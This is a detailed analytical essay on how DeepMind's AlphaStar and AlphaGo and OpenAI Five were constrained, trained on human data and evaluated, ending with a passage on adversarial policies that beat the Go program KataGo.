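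MaNa then beat the camera prototype in their exhibition game. Under the uniform prior used for the other matches, one loss is consistent with the prototype having a win probability anywhere from about 1% to 84%, so it does not refute the internal rating. MaNa had already played five games against related agents, and the prototype had trained for only seven days, half as long as the December league. The loss could have come from the camera, the short training, MaNa's experience or chance.

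DeepMind had the idea of a camera before the loss, since the agent that lost was already using one. But the internal leaderboard only weakly supported DeepMind's explanation of the December wins. It compared agents with other agents, and even if a camera agent matched the full-view agent, that would not explain the bursts of speed.

### The limits of 2019

For the version that went on to reach Grandmaster on the ladder, DeepMind worked out new conditions with professional players and Blizzard employees. They covered three things:

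- **Speed.** AlphaStar could execute at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five-second window, a sustained rate of 264 a minute.
- **Vision.** The agent saw the game through a movable camera. For enemy units outside it, the agent received only their owner, position and display type (a label that marks, for example, an enemy building now out of sight as a snapshot). It could place buildings only inside the camera's view.
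- **Delay.** About 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action. The agent also decided in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later and sometimes several seconds later.

If the agent looked exactly every 370 milliseconds, it would see a surprise attack between 0 and 370 milliseconds after it began and respond 110 milliseconds later, for an average total delay of about 295 milliseconds. Irregular gaps between looks make the average longer, because a surprise is more likely to fall into a long gap than a short one. The agent learned to choose its own gaps during training, but it first encountered the 110-millisecond delay when it played people, because that delay came from the network connection and the computation in live games.

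The speed limit still permits short bursts. StarCraft II advances in steps of 45 milliseconds, so an agent that acted at every step could use its 22 actions in one second and then have to wait four seconds. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Oriol Vinyals, who led the project with David Silver, said that the team had also set limits over longer windows and that the agent's speed never rose above what was statistically plausible for good players.

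Measurements from the ladder support him. StarCraft II counts actions differently from DeepMind's limiter, which is why its figures can exceed 264.

| Race | AlphaStar Final, average APM | Humans, average APM | AlphaStar Final, exceeded 0.1% of the time | Humans, exceeded 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 554 | 789 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 537 | 907 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 823 | 1,663 |

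AlphaStar acted more slowly than people, both on average and at its peaks. Rock Paper Shotgun noted that people waste more of their actions, a caution that also applied in January.

AlphaStar's interface differed from a human player's. The agent could select groups of units anywhere on the map, and it could aim more accurately than a person outside its camera view, though less accurately inside it. It could also read information that people have to remember or work out, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades. Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent did not seem to exploit its extra abilities, and they attribute this to its having learned from human games.

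The paper's main evidence for this is a statement by TLO. He wrote that AlphaStar had "excellent and precise control" but did not feel superhuman, and that it was better than people in some respects and worse in others. When he attacked in several places, it no longer caught everything at once. TLO knew the agent well and had played its less restricted predecessor, but his statement isn't an independent check, because he had advised DeepMind on the limits and was an author of the paper.

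### What the limits did to AlphaStar's strength

DeepMind tested the limits in ablations, experiments that change only one part of a system. To test the camera, the team compared two agents that had only learned to imitate people. Against Elite, the built-in computer opponent, the agent without a camera won 96% of its games and the agent with one won 87%, a difference of about 220 Elo points. But neither agent had gone through reinforcement learning, which might have taught the second one to use its camera better. The January agents' ratings nearly converged after a week, which suggests that it would have.

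For the speed limit, the team trained agents by reinforcement learning under different limits and rated them against a fixed set of other agents. The chart in the paper gives these ratings:

| Limit, relative to AlphaStar's | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 1,392 |
| 200% | About 1,415 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 25% | About 1,415 |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 0% | 0 |

The lower half of the table is unsurprising, because an agent that can hardly act can't win. But agents with half of AlphaStar's allowance did just as well as those with all of it, and agents with a looser limit or none did worse. The 148-point gap between no limit and the normal limit means the agent with the normal limit would win about 70% of games between the two on the usual Elo scale, or roughly 60% to 65% by the formulas printed in the paper.

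Vinyals and colleagues call the result surprising and tentatively suggest that an agent with no limit on how often it can act may spend its training perfecting micro-tactics, the fine control of individual units, and learn fewer strategies. Without a limit, better unit control wins more games right away, while a new strategy usually loses at first because the agent plays it badly. A speed limit caps what the agent can gain from control, which makes strategy relatively more worthwhile.

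The explanation is plausible, but part of the unlimited agent's deficit could come from a mismatch between its training and test opponents. It trained against copies of itself that also had no limit. Its opponents in the rating games came largely from AlphaStar's full league, where the normal limit applied. These slower opponents may have played strategies that its copies had given up.

The ablations were also smaller than the real training run. They used one map and one pairing of races, left out the exploiter agents and stopped after ten billion steps. With more time, an unlimited agent might have mastered unit control and moved on to strategy. Choi's thesis reports 11,000 games per rating, so luck in those games hardly matters, but a second training run with the same settings could have produced a stronger or weaker agent.

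DeepMind also tested the imitation-only agent against itself under various action limits, and the normal limit did not lower its win rate. An agent that only copies people apparently gains little from taking more than 22 actions in five seconds. The normal limit therefore matters mainly because reinforcement learning would otherwise train the agent to use the extra speed.

### Heroes, items and reactions in Dota 2

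OpenAI restricted the content of its game much more than DeepMind did. It limited the pool to 17 heroes and removed the Illusion Rune and three items (Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style and Necronomicon), all of which let a player control several units at once. Berner and colleagues say they left these out to avoid the technical complexity, so this restriction was for the developers' convenience, not for fairness. Early matches had further restrictions. In June 2018, both teams had to play the same five heroes and could not use items that make a hero invisible.

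Limits on speed and vision take an advantage away from the program, but limits on content, such as a smaller pool of heroes, are more likely to help it. If no hero appears twice, 17 heroes allow about 4.9 million match-ups between two teams of five, and 117 heroes allow more than 20 quadrillion. OpenAI Five drew its training teams at random from the small pool, so it could practise with every hero in many combinations. Its professional opponents could not use most of the heroes they knew or any strategy that relied on them.

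OpenAI tested how much a larger pool of heroes would slow training. In small experiments, agents that trained with 80 heroes took about 20% longer to reach a given skill than agents that trained with 17. This suggests that the small pool was not essential to the program's strength. But the comparison covered only early training, used only the smallest set of heroes in the rating games, and did not measure how well an agent would do against professionals who could choose from all 80.

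OpenAI Five's reaction time came from how the team connected the network to the game. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second, and the program observed every fourth frame. The game advanced four more frames while the network computed its response. An unexpected event could happen at any point in the four frames between observations, so the response came five to eight frames after the event, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217 milliseconds.

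The team chose this arrangement partly to save computing power and partly to bring the program closer to human speed. Berner and colleagues compare the program's reaction time with the about 250 milliseconds a person takes in a simple visual test, and add that people probably take longer in a real game. OpenAI Five's reaction time also stayed the same however much was happening on the map. A player watching one fight may miss the start of another, but the program received all the information available to its team at every step, without having to click on anything or move a camera.

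Berner and colleagues doubt that these differences biased the matches much. They were studying planning and did not want to use computing power to process images. That is a good reason for the design, but it doesn't show that the differences had no effect. OpenAI Five never had to learn to divide its attention, whereas the later AlphaStar did, and TLO could exploit how it did so.

### Five couriers or one

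OpenAI changed its most important remaining restriction days before The International in August 2018. Until then, each hero had its own courier that enemies could not kill, whereas a team in normal Dota at the time shared one courier that could die.

Under the old rule, the program's five couriers delivered healing items without interruption, so wounded heroes could stay at the front and keep attacking instead of going home to recover. In its report on the tournament, OpenAI attributes OpenAI Five's "signature high-pressure playstyle" to these extra couriers. Many observers felt they were watching a different game, and OpenAI switched to a single courier because of feedback from the Dota community. OpenAI expected the change to weaken the program for a while.

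Before the agent's first game at the tournament, about 96% of the versions published during its training came from the period when the game was played with five couriers. But OpenAI did not blame the change in courier rules for either defeat there.

OpenAI may be right, since the program had already lost two games to Team Secret under the old rule. Its opponents at The International were also much stronger than the commentators it had beaten earlier that month, and a third party had chosen the heroes. But OpenAI did not report a match between agents with more and less practice under the new rule. A style that depends on constant healing deliveries should work less well when deliveries become scarce, and the six days of training with one courier may not have been enough for the program to learn another.

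OpenAI Five kept some of its old style after the rule ended. Berner and colleagues write that it still relied heavily on large group fights after its play had become more human in other ways. Rerun, the agent that OpenAI later trained from scratch, never had five couriers. Comparing its style with OpenAI Five's would help show how much of that reliance came from the original rule.

### A mechanical handicap or a push towards human play

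The limits may only have removed advantages unrelated to skill at the game. On this reading, a cap on actions is like a weight class in boxing, which restricts who may compete but doesn't change the best way to box. None of the limits gave AlphaStar any information about what people tend to do. In the ablation, the cap also made AlphaStar stronger against other programs, which would not be expected of an adaptation to people in particular.

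MaNa's reaction to the December games also supports this reading. He played AlphaStar before the stricter limits were introduced, and was impressed by "a very human style of gameplay" that he had not expected. If AlphaStar already played like a person when it had a wide view and could act in fast bursts, the limits can't be the main reason for the resemblance.

TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that before DeepMind limited AlphaStar's action rate, its style was "a little bit degenerate", with one favoured unit and one perfectly executed attack that ended the game. He saw more varied strategies very quickly after the change. Vinyals agreed that the limitations had made AlphaStar's skills possible. He wanted the agent to face decisions that people make constantly but an agent with unlimited attention never has to make, such as whether to move some units to safety because it can't control them all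 at once.

The restrictions could even have made AlphaStar better at beating people without any data about them. It trained against other agents under the same limits. If those limits made the agents retreat, divide their attention and mix their armies more like people do, AlphaStar was training against something closer to human play.

TLO's recollection is weak evidence for this, because he and Vinyals were both describing their own project, and DeepMind made many other changes in the same months. The 2019 league included exploiter agents, which trained to find weaknesses in the other agents, and defending against them could have produced the variety that TLO noticed. The couriers are a clearer case, because OpenAI itself traced a style of play to a match rule that people do not play under.

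The camera helped human opponents by making AlphaStar more vulnerable to attacks in several places at once. Professionals practise these attacks, which had been much less useful against an agent that saw everything. Other agents in the league could learn them too, so training may have reduced this weakness, but TLO still found some of it in the later version.

On both readings, the rules changed which strategies were worth learning. The readings differ on whether training under human limits helps more against people than against other programs. A team could test this by training one agent with the limits and another without them, then applying the limits to both in every test game. If the two were equally strong against other programs but the first did better against people, training under the limits would have done more than remove a mechanical advantage. DeepMind's speed ablation comes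 closest to this design, but all its test opponents were programs.

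## Human play inside training and internal tests

AlphaStar learned from recordings of almost a million human games, which could have made it better suited to human opponents even if it had never played one. If it did unusually well against people, the recordings might therefore be the reason, rather than DeepMind's response to the games with TLO and MaNa.

An agent that starts by copying good human players is stronger against everyone, because it doesn't have to rediscover how to run an economy and build an army. It may also be better prepared for people in particular. In self-play it plays against a copy of itself, so if it keeps some human habits, it practises against those habits too and can learn to beat people rather than only imitate them.

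### AlphaStar's replays

AlphaStar's training began with anonymised game replays that Blizzard had released. Vinyals and colleagues used 971,000 of them, all by players rated above 3,500 MMR, the top 22% of the ladder. They trained a separate network for each race.

At each step of a replay, the network received a description of the game at that moment and assigned a probability to every possible action. The learning algorithm then adjusted the parameters to make the player's actual choice more probable. The error for one decision is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that choice, so the error falls from 1.61 at 20% to 0.69 at 50%. Over many replays, the network learns how often people choose each action in similar positions, including bad actions.

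The team then trained the network further on 16,000 winning games by players above 6,200 MMR. In Protoss games, this raised its win rate against Elite from 87% to 96%. The version that played TLO and MaNa had also started by imitating human games. DeepMind (2019) reported that its imitation agent beat Elite in 95% of games, and put Elite at about the level of a human player in Gold, the third-lowest of the ladder's seven leagues.

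For each replay, the team also recorded a summary of the player's strategy, called z. It lists the first 20 buildings and units in the order the player built them, and the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared during the game. The network received z as an extra input. Two players in the same position may have different plans, and z let the network learn which actions go with which plan. In 10% of cases the team set z to zero, so the network also learned to play without an assigned strategy.

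The replays influenced the design of AlphaStar's network as well as its parameters. Vinyals and colleagues chose and tuned the network's components by how well they did in supervised learning, the stage in which the network imitates people. An imitation agent with the simplest design won almost none of its games against Elite, while one with every added component won 87%.

### Human strategies during self-play

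After the imitation stage, AlphaStar improved through games between agents, which could easily have erased much of the variety it had learned. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that already fights well with ground units. When it tries air units, it handles them badly and loses more often, so it goes back to ground units. It is very unlikely to make, by chance, the thousands of suitable decisions in a row needed to find out how good air units can be.

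DeepMind used the human data in three ways to prevent this:

1. Every agent in the league started from the parameters of the imitation network.
2. In some games, a main agent (the kind that DeepMind later entered on the ladder) received a z drawn at random from the human replays and earned extra rewards for following it. In other games it was free to choose its own strategy.
3. Throughout training, agents paid a penalty when their action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network.

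The extra rewards depended on how closely the agent followed z. For the build order, the team used edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into another. If z begins with pylon, gateway, gateway and the agent builds pylon, gateway, forge, the distance is 1. For the list of things that appeared during the game, the team counted the entries where the agent and z differed. Each type of extra reward was active 25% of the time, while the reward for winning was always active.

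The penalty used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the imitation network gives action a the probability p(a) and the current agent gives it q(a), the divergence is

KL = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

Suppose the imitation network chooses air units 10% of the time in some position and ground units otherwise. An agent that does the same incurs no penalty. If its probability of choosing air units drops to 1%, the divergence is 0.14, and at 0.1% it is 0.37. The agent can still depart from the network's choices if winning more games outweighs the penalty, but the penalty becomes large if it abandons a human option completely.

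Vinyals and colleagues say they used human data to help the agent discover strategies and to encourage "robust behaviour against likely human play". DeepMind also described the penalty as a way to "bias exploration towards human strategies". These statements are the clearest signs that DeepMind designed AlphaStar's training with human opponents in mind. The human replays served that purpose without any feedback from a match.

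The exploiters also kept bringing human play back into the league. Main exploiters trained against the current main agents. When one beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation network. League exploiters, which looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league, had a 25% chance of the same reset whenever the system saved a copy. Each reset therefore started a new attack from human play, which the exploiter could develop into something no person would try.

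On the ladder, AlphaStar played without an assigned z, so DeepMind did not tell it to open like any particular person. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional who had advised the team, described its strategies and style as "entirely its own", and MaNa, another professional adviser, said it had developed strategies different from those of human players. They may be right about its style, but an agent that plays unlike a person can still be well prepared for people if its training opponents often used human strategies.

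### AlphaStar without human data

DeepMind tested how much the human data mattered by training agents with less of it. The ratings below come from Vinyals and colleagues, who gave a bot that never acts a rating of zero.

| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Trained without human data | 149 |
| Built-in "very easy" bot, for comparison | 418 |
| Built-in Elite bot, for comparison | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
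| Reinforcement learning, starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and z | 1,540 |

The agent without human data rated below the very easy bot. Starting from the imitation network made the agent much stronger, but most of that strength came from imitation, and reinforcement learning added only 84 points. With the penalty, reinforcement learning added 464 points. The extra 380 points correspond to winning about 90% of games on the usual Elo scale, or 72% to 83% by the formulas printed in the paper. The agents apparently learned far more from playing each other when the penalty kept them from forgetting what they had learned from human play.

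The experiment used the same small setup as the speed-limit test, with one map and no exploiters. Its ten billion steps would have taken about two days at the full league's pace of roughly 50,000 steps per second, while the league trained for 44 days. An agent without human data might have discovered much more in 44 days, though DeepMind thought there was "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without some prior knowledge.

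The team also added the components in a fixed order, so the table does not show the separate value of each. If the team had added z before the penalty, z might have added more than 140 points, because it would have been the only component preserving human strategies during training.

The choice of test opponents makes it harder to tell whether an agent's rating reflects general strength or preparation for human play. The opponents included 40 early agents from the full league and 17 agents that DeepMind had trained to follow chosen strategies. All of them had learned from human replays, so an agent that practised human strategies might do better against them than against other equally strong opponents.

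This can't explain the poor result of the agent without human data, since a rating below a very easy scripted bot is a sign that the agent was weak. But it could explain part of the last 140 points. Agents with z had practised against copies following human strategies, and some of their test opponents also followed human strategies. DeepMind could have checked by testing the same agents against strong opponents trained without human data, but the comparison in the paper includes none.

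### Seventeen stand-ins for people

Vinyals and colleagues used the 17 agents in that test group, which they call validation agents, to check whether the main agents could cope with strategies from outside the league. The developers picked these strategies by hand. One was the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player attacks early in the game by building defensive towers beside the opponent's base. Another was to build flying units early.

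DeepMind trained each validation agent without exploiters and with z fixed at one of the chosen strategies. An agent given the cannon rush practised it repeatedly, whereas an ordinary main agent would have received many different values of z. DeepMind kept the validation agents out of the main league, so AlphaStar did not learn from its games against them.

The main agents played 160 games against each validation agent at different points in training, and DeepMind counted a strategy as beaten if the main agents won more than 80. The share of beaten strategies rose steadily over the 44 days. The chart's axis label and the main text both support this result, but the caption reverses it, describing a growing share of validation agents that beat the main agents.

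Counting beaten strategies is a coarse measure. A strategy counts as beaten whether the main agent wins 81 of 160 games against it or all 160. If the two were equally strong, the main agent would still win a majority by luck nearly half the time. A steady rise in the count over many checkpoints is better evidence than any single count, but it could come from narrow improvements against a few strategies or large ones against all of them.

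Unlike human opponents, the validation agents could play the same surprise strategy thousands of times without getting tired, and DeepMind could test every new version of AlphaStar against them. A ladder test might go dozens of games without a single cannon rush. The agents let DeepMind run a controlled test of whether AlphaStar could survive a particular plan, which matters against people.

The validation agents are less convincing as models of how people play. They had trained to follow one plan, using AlphaStar's own network and interface. A person who starts a cannon rush may abandon it when the opponent spots the first tower, pretend to continue, or try something else in the next game. The test therefore covers the choice of strategy better than the way people carry it out, adapt it or bluff.

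The strategies may not have been new to AlphaStar either, although it had not seen these 17 opponents. Vinyals and colleagues take the improvement as evidence of robustness to "unseen strategies", but z came from human replays for the main agents too. A cannon rush is a well-known opening, so the replays probably included it, and the main agents may have both played it and faced it in self-play.

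The validation agents could have influenced AlphaStar's design, because DeepMind included them among the opponents when comparing training methods. If DeepMind kept a method because it did well in those comparisons, the agents' hand-picked strategies affected the design. Vinyals and colleagues do not say whether they ran the comparisons before or after settling on the final design. They describe the finished league's games against validation agents only as an evaluation.

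### AlphaGo's human network and its removal

AlphaGo's search used the policy network that imitated strong players to suggest moves for both sides. The search therefore looked most closely at the opponent's replies that a strong human would probably choose.

This could give it an advantage against people that it would not have against an equally strong program with a more unusual style. It could also be a weakness when a person played a move that people rarely play. Lee Sedol's 78th move may have been such a case, although David Silver also blamed the search and the learning algorithm for AlphaGo's delusions.

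Human games influenced the value network less directly. It learned from games played by the self-play network, which was developed from the imitation network, so human play affected it only through the positions that the self-play network tended to reach.

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games. Berner and colleagues explain that it replaced imitation with search. The network began with random parameters and suggested moves, and the search looked ahead to find better ones. The network then learned to predict the moves the search selected, which gave the next search a better starting point. Search thus provided the examples of good play that AlphaGo's first network had needed from experts.

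Zero later overtook Master, whose training had started from human games, so human games were not necessary for strength in Go. DeepMind's papers report no matches between Zero and professionals, so they don't show whether training without human games made a difference against people in particular.

The same replacement would have been difficult in StarCraft. Go has simple rules and no hidden pieces, so a program can look ahead exactly. Vinyals and colleagues designed AlphaStar to learn without search because planning with an inaccurate model of the game causes problems. AlphaStar therefore had no search to find better moves than its network's own, and DeepMind relied on human play to start the network's training.

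### Human purchases in OpenAI Five's training

OpenAI came much closer to excluding human games. Berner and colleagues write in one appendix that OpenAI Five trained without any human gameplay data, but in a footnote elsewhere they note that the system inserted items during training in line with human buying habits. They call this "the only place in our system which relies on data from human games".

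The data covered only purchases, so OpenAI Five did not learn from it how people move, fight or work together. But because copies of the program carried these items in self-play, it practised against equipment human opponents were likely to have. DeepMind did something similar on a much larger scale by sampling z from replays. OpenAI's earlier one-against-one bot had instead practised with item builds from a list the developers approved.

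OpenAI put most of its human knowledge of item buying into hand-written rules. Berner and colleagues thank Michael Cohen, known as Tortedelini, for Dota guides and item builds. One rule determined which heroes should buy items that benefit the whole team, such as wards, which reveal parts of the map. In human teams, the heroes who will end the game with the least wealth usually buy these items. OpenAI trained the network to predict each hero's final wealth rank, and the rule used those predictions to follow the human custom.

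Berner and colleagues note that OpenAI wrote rules for buying items, while DeepMind used statistics from human replays to teach AlphaStar comparable decisions, such as what to build. Both methods drew on human experience, but DeepMind's network could learn what good players do from examples, while OpenAI's developers had to decide this themselves.

### The rewards OpenAI chose

The largest human contribution to OpenAI Five was probably its reward function. A Dota game can last tens of thousands of steps, and a single reward for winning says very little about which of them were good. OpenAI's developers therefore gave the program points for events that players generally consider good and took points away for bad ones. Some of the values were:

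| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| The hero's own death | −1 |
| Losing the courier | −2 |

Killing an enemy had a negative value because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, for which the program earned separate points. The deduction kept the total from becoming too large. OpenAI then subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's points, so that one side could gain only if the other lost.

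Heroes collect gold and destroy things much faster as they grow stronger, so the developers also had to keep rewards late in the game from outweighing earlier ones. They multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes that had passed. At the start of the game, collecting about 830 gold earned a hero as many points as winning. After half an hour, earning that many points took almost 3,900 gold.

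With such a detailed reward function, the program might learn to play the way its developers thought was right, even where another way would win more often. OpenAI found a small example by accident. While repairing a failed surgery, a team member discovered that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero raised its win rate to about 55% against the unchanged version. Berner and colleagues believe training had missed this improvement because it hardly changed the program's reward.

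The team also trained an agent whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost. To their surprise, it reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, about 50 points above their hand-written bot, though it needed far more practice than agents with the full reward function. It played the beginning of the game less well but learned to coordinate fights near the end. The agent therefore didn't need the developers' knowledge to play Dota competently. But this small experiment stopped far below the rating of 254 reached by the version that beat OG, so it is unclear whether the program could have become that strong without that knowledge.

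The rewards encouraged every copy of the program to collect gold, protect its towers and avoid dying, as people do. This may have made self-play somewhat more like a human game, although the rewards did not describe the habits of human opponents. Berner and colleagues think the reward function probably influenced the program's style, but they did not measure by how much.

### Preparing for strategies nobody had recorded

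OpenAI made up for the lack of human games by varying the conditions of self-play. It varied the items, the heroes' starting strength and the line-ups. It also varied the order in which heroes improved their abilities, because a human opponent might not follow OpenAI's fixed schedule.

Some of the variation served instead to help the agents explore the game, whoever their future opponents were. Early in training, the monster Roshan killed any hero who came near, so the agents learned to stay away and no longer tried to fight it by the time they were strong enough to kill it. OpenAI therefore set Roshan's health to a random value between zero and full, so that even weak agents sometimes killed it and discovered the reward.

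Of these variations, only the purchases reflected how often people do something. Random teams covered the heroes people might choose well, because every possible line-up from the pool could occur. Random starting conditions were less suited to preparing for a tactic like creep pulling, which had beaten the one-against-one bot, because it depends on what a player does over several minutes. OpenAI Five could train against such tactics only if its copies discovered them, and otherwise had to rely on its general skill.

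In matches where the teams took turns picking heroes, OpenAI used the network's estimate of OpenAI Five's chance of winning with each possible line-up and assumed that the opponent would make the best reply. The network had learned its estimates from games in which copies of OpenAI Five controlled both teams, so its estimates for matches against people were based on how OpenAI Five would play both line-ups. Before the first game against OG, the estimate rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after the human team's first pick.

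Such estimates can mislead when people play a hero differently than the program does. OpenAI Five gave Earthshaker a low value because it had trouble with the shape of one of the hero's spells. A human expert without that difficulty would get more out of the hero. OpenAI Five also rated OG's pick of Riki as the best available, though people and the program play Riki very differently. OpenAI Five's two wins don't show whether these estimates were accurate for a human team.

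The reference pool had the same limitation. DeepMind's validation agents followed typical human strategies, but Berner and colleagues describe no such agents in OpenAI's pool. OpenAI had to test the program against people to learn whether its varied training had prepared it for them.

The table lists what people contributed to each system apart from match results.

| System | Human games in training | Developers' knowledge of the game | Opponents in automatic tests |
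|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, up to Master | Policy network learned to predict strong players' moves | Hand-made input features and rollouts | Other versions of AlphaGo and other Go programs |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | Rules of Go, without the earlier features or rollouts | Its own best earlier version, then older versions of AlphaGo |
| AlphaStar | 971,000 replays for imitation, the penalty and z | Contents of z and choice of validation strategies | League agents, built-in bots and 17 validation agents |
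| OpenAI Five | How often people buy each item for each hero | Reward function, item and ability builds, other hand-written rules, choice of what to randomise | 83 reference agents, mostly its own earlier versions |

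## Did the agents become specialised in beating human styles?

A team that keeps whichever version does best against people is selecting for an average. Let h(s) be the share of games in which people use strategy s, and let u(A, s) be agent A's win rate against that strategy. The agent with the best human results is the one with the highest value of

H(A) = Σ h(s) · u(A, s)

Robust play has a different aim, which is the best possible result against whichever strategy suits the agent least:

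W(A) = min u(A, s), taken over all strategies s

If people never use a strategy, its share h(s) is zero, so it has no effect on H, but it can still determine W on its own.

An invented example with two agents and three strategies shows how far the measures can differ. People rush in 70% of their games, open economically in the other 30%, and never play the third, odd strategy.

| | Rush | Economic opening | Odd strategy | Human test (H) | Worst case (W) |
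|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Agent B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.635 | 0.55 |

A team that tested both agents on people would choose A, whose average is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.74. A would appear to be 86 Elo points stronger than B. But A loses nine games in ten to the odd strategy, while B wins more than half. The team would still choose A if people played the odd strategy slightly more often, because A stays ahead until they play it in about 19% of games.

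A team can also end up with A without using any human results. If copies of the agent rush in 70% of their self-play games and open economically in the rest, self-play favours A for the same reason. A gap in an agent's play therefore doesn't show that the agent is specialised in beating human styles. To show that, the agent would have to do better against people than against equally strong programs.

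DeepMind found a milder gap of this kind when it compared training methods for AlphaStar in tests without human opponents. One agent trained by plain self-play. Another used the method that DeepMind adopted, which splits training between self-play and games against the earlier versions that the agent finds hardest to beat. Vinyals and colleagues rated the two almost equally, at 1,519 and 1,540 Elo respectively. But against the past version it found hardest to beat, the plain self-play agent won only 46% of games on average, compared with 71% for the other agent.

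### AlphaGo Zero against the versions that beat professionals

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and DeepMind did not use results against people to choose between its checkpoints. After three days of training, it played the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the time limits and conditions of the match in Seoul. Silver and colleagues report that Zero won 100–0, using four of Google's specialised processors against the older program's 48. Under the uniform prior used for the human matches, that score implies a lead of about 570 Elo points or more. A larger version of Zero, trained for 40 days, later beat Master by 89 games to 11.

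These results suggest that the programs' strength was general. Self-play alone produced a Go program far stronger than one that had beaten a top professional, so developers did not need to tailor a program to human opponents to reach that level.

DeepMind also compared learning from people with learning from self-play more directly. It trained a network with Zero's design to predict the moves of strong players on KGS, an online Go server. This network predicted human moves better than Zero's did, with 60.4% accuracy on KGS games, but Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues suggest that Zero may have been learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". Zero rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It did not learn ladders, a capturing sequence that human beginners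 learn early, until much later in training.

This evidence does not settle whether the version that beat Lee was specialised in human styles. If it was, it should have done especially badly against an opponent that plays unlike a person, and its 100–0 loss to Zero fits that. But Zero could also have won 100–0 simply by being much stronger. Only games between Zero and professionals could have separated the two explanations, and DeepMind's papers report none. Even those games might not have helped, because Master had already won all 60 of its online games. If Zero had also won every game, the results would not have shown whether Zero or Master was better suited to human opponents.

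Zero still had some connection to the earlier matches, since its designers had watched AlphaGo's delusions in Seoul and Fan Hui co-wrote the paper. But the Go knowledge that Silver and colleagues list as built into the program covers only the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board and its symmetries, and includes nothing about how people play.

AlphaGo Zero's opponents were mostly other versions of AlphaGo, which leaves open whether it had learned to beat only similar programs. DeepMind partly addressed this with AlphaZero, a successor that also plays chess and shogi. According to DeepMind (2018), AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six against Stockfish, a leading chess engine that other developers had built differently. DeepMind also started some matches from common human openings to check that the result was robust. These results are good evidence of AlphaZero's strength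 against an unrelated program, but they don't test how it plays against humans.

### Rerun and OpenAI Five's changing style

Like AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI's Rerun started again from random parameters and overtook the agent that had beaten the champions. It won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which corresponds to a lead of about 20 points on OpenAI's TrueSkill scale. It needed about a fifth of the original run's computation, and Berner and colleagues believe it would have kept improving if they had not stopped it.

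Ten months of matches against professionals had no effect on Rerun's parameters, so its success is also evidence that the agents were strong in general, not just against human styles. But Rerun used the finished design, so the result can't show how well the team would have done if it had never tested its agents on people.

Rerun's 98% win rate against OpenAI Five does not rule out that OpenAI Five was specialised. An agent that had given up some general strength to do better against people would lose heavily to an equally well-designed agent that had not. Berner and colleagues have a simpler explanation, which is that repeated surgery left OpenAI Five stuck at a lower level. OpenAI could have tested the two explanations by entering Rerun in a second public Arena. If Rerun had lost to the public more often than OpenAI Five did, OpenAI Five would have looked specialised. Berner and colleagues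 report no professional match for Rerun.

OpenAI Five's shift towards human habits, such as concentrating resources on its strongest heroes, is a different kind of evidence, because it happened with almost no human data. Some differences from human play remained to the end. OpenAI Five was quicker to use up items and powerful abilities that recharge slowly than people, who tend to save them for a better opportunity.

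An agent can play like people without being good at beating them, since the best reply to someone who favours rock is paper. But the resemblance could have helped OpenAI Five by making self-play better practice for human opponents, even though nobody selected for that. The evidence that the style changed is also weak. Berner and colleagues call the style "difficult to analyze rigorously" and base their description on comments from human players. Meanwhile, OpenAI had brought the game closer to normal Dota by replacing the five couriers with one and adding heroes and items.

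OG's captain, N0tail, thought that people would beat the program once they knew it better. In an April 2019 blog post about the match, Irpan quotes him as sure that OG could win one game out of five. N0tail expected to start winning "very very reliably" over 50 games. He believed the program had flaws in how it handled vision, meaning what each team can see of the map.

In terms of the invented example, people who study an agent change h(s). Once they notice that the odd strategy works, they play it more often, and A's average falls towards its worst case. An agent selected for its results in people's first few games against it could lose its advantage by their fiftieth. Nobody tested N0tail's prediction. Irpan also expected somebody in the public Arena to find a simple trick that the program couldn't handle, but the published totals don't show whether anyone did.

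### The hole in KataGo's play

Researchers have since found a strategy in Go that works much like the invented odd one. It beats KataGo, an open-source program that learns by self-play and chooses its moves by search, as AlphaGo Zero did. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how to train an opponent, called an adversary, for this purpose:

1. Freeze a copy of KataGo so that it can't learn.
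2. Let the adversary play against it many times, and train the adversary only on its own side of the games.
3. Whenever the adversary's search considers how KataGo might reply, use KataGo's own network to predict the move.

The best-known adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the adversary wins 97.3% of games when KataGo searches 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one step of looking ahead), a setting at which KataGo is superhuman. Yet even amateurs beat the adversary, and KataGo beats amateurs, so Go is non-transitive in practice too.

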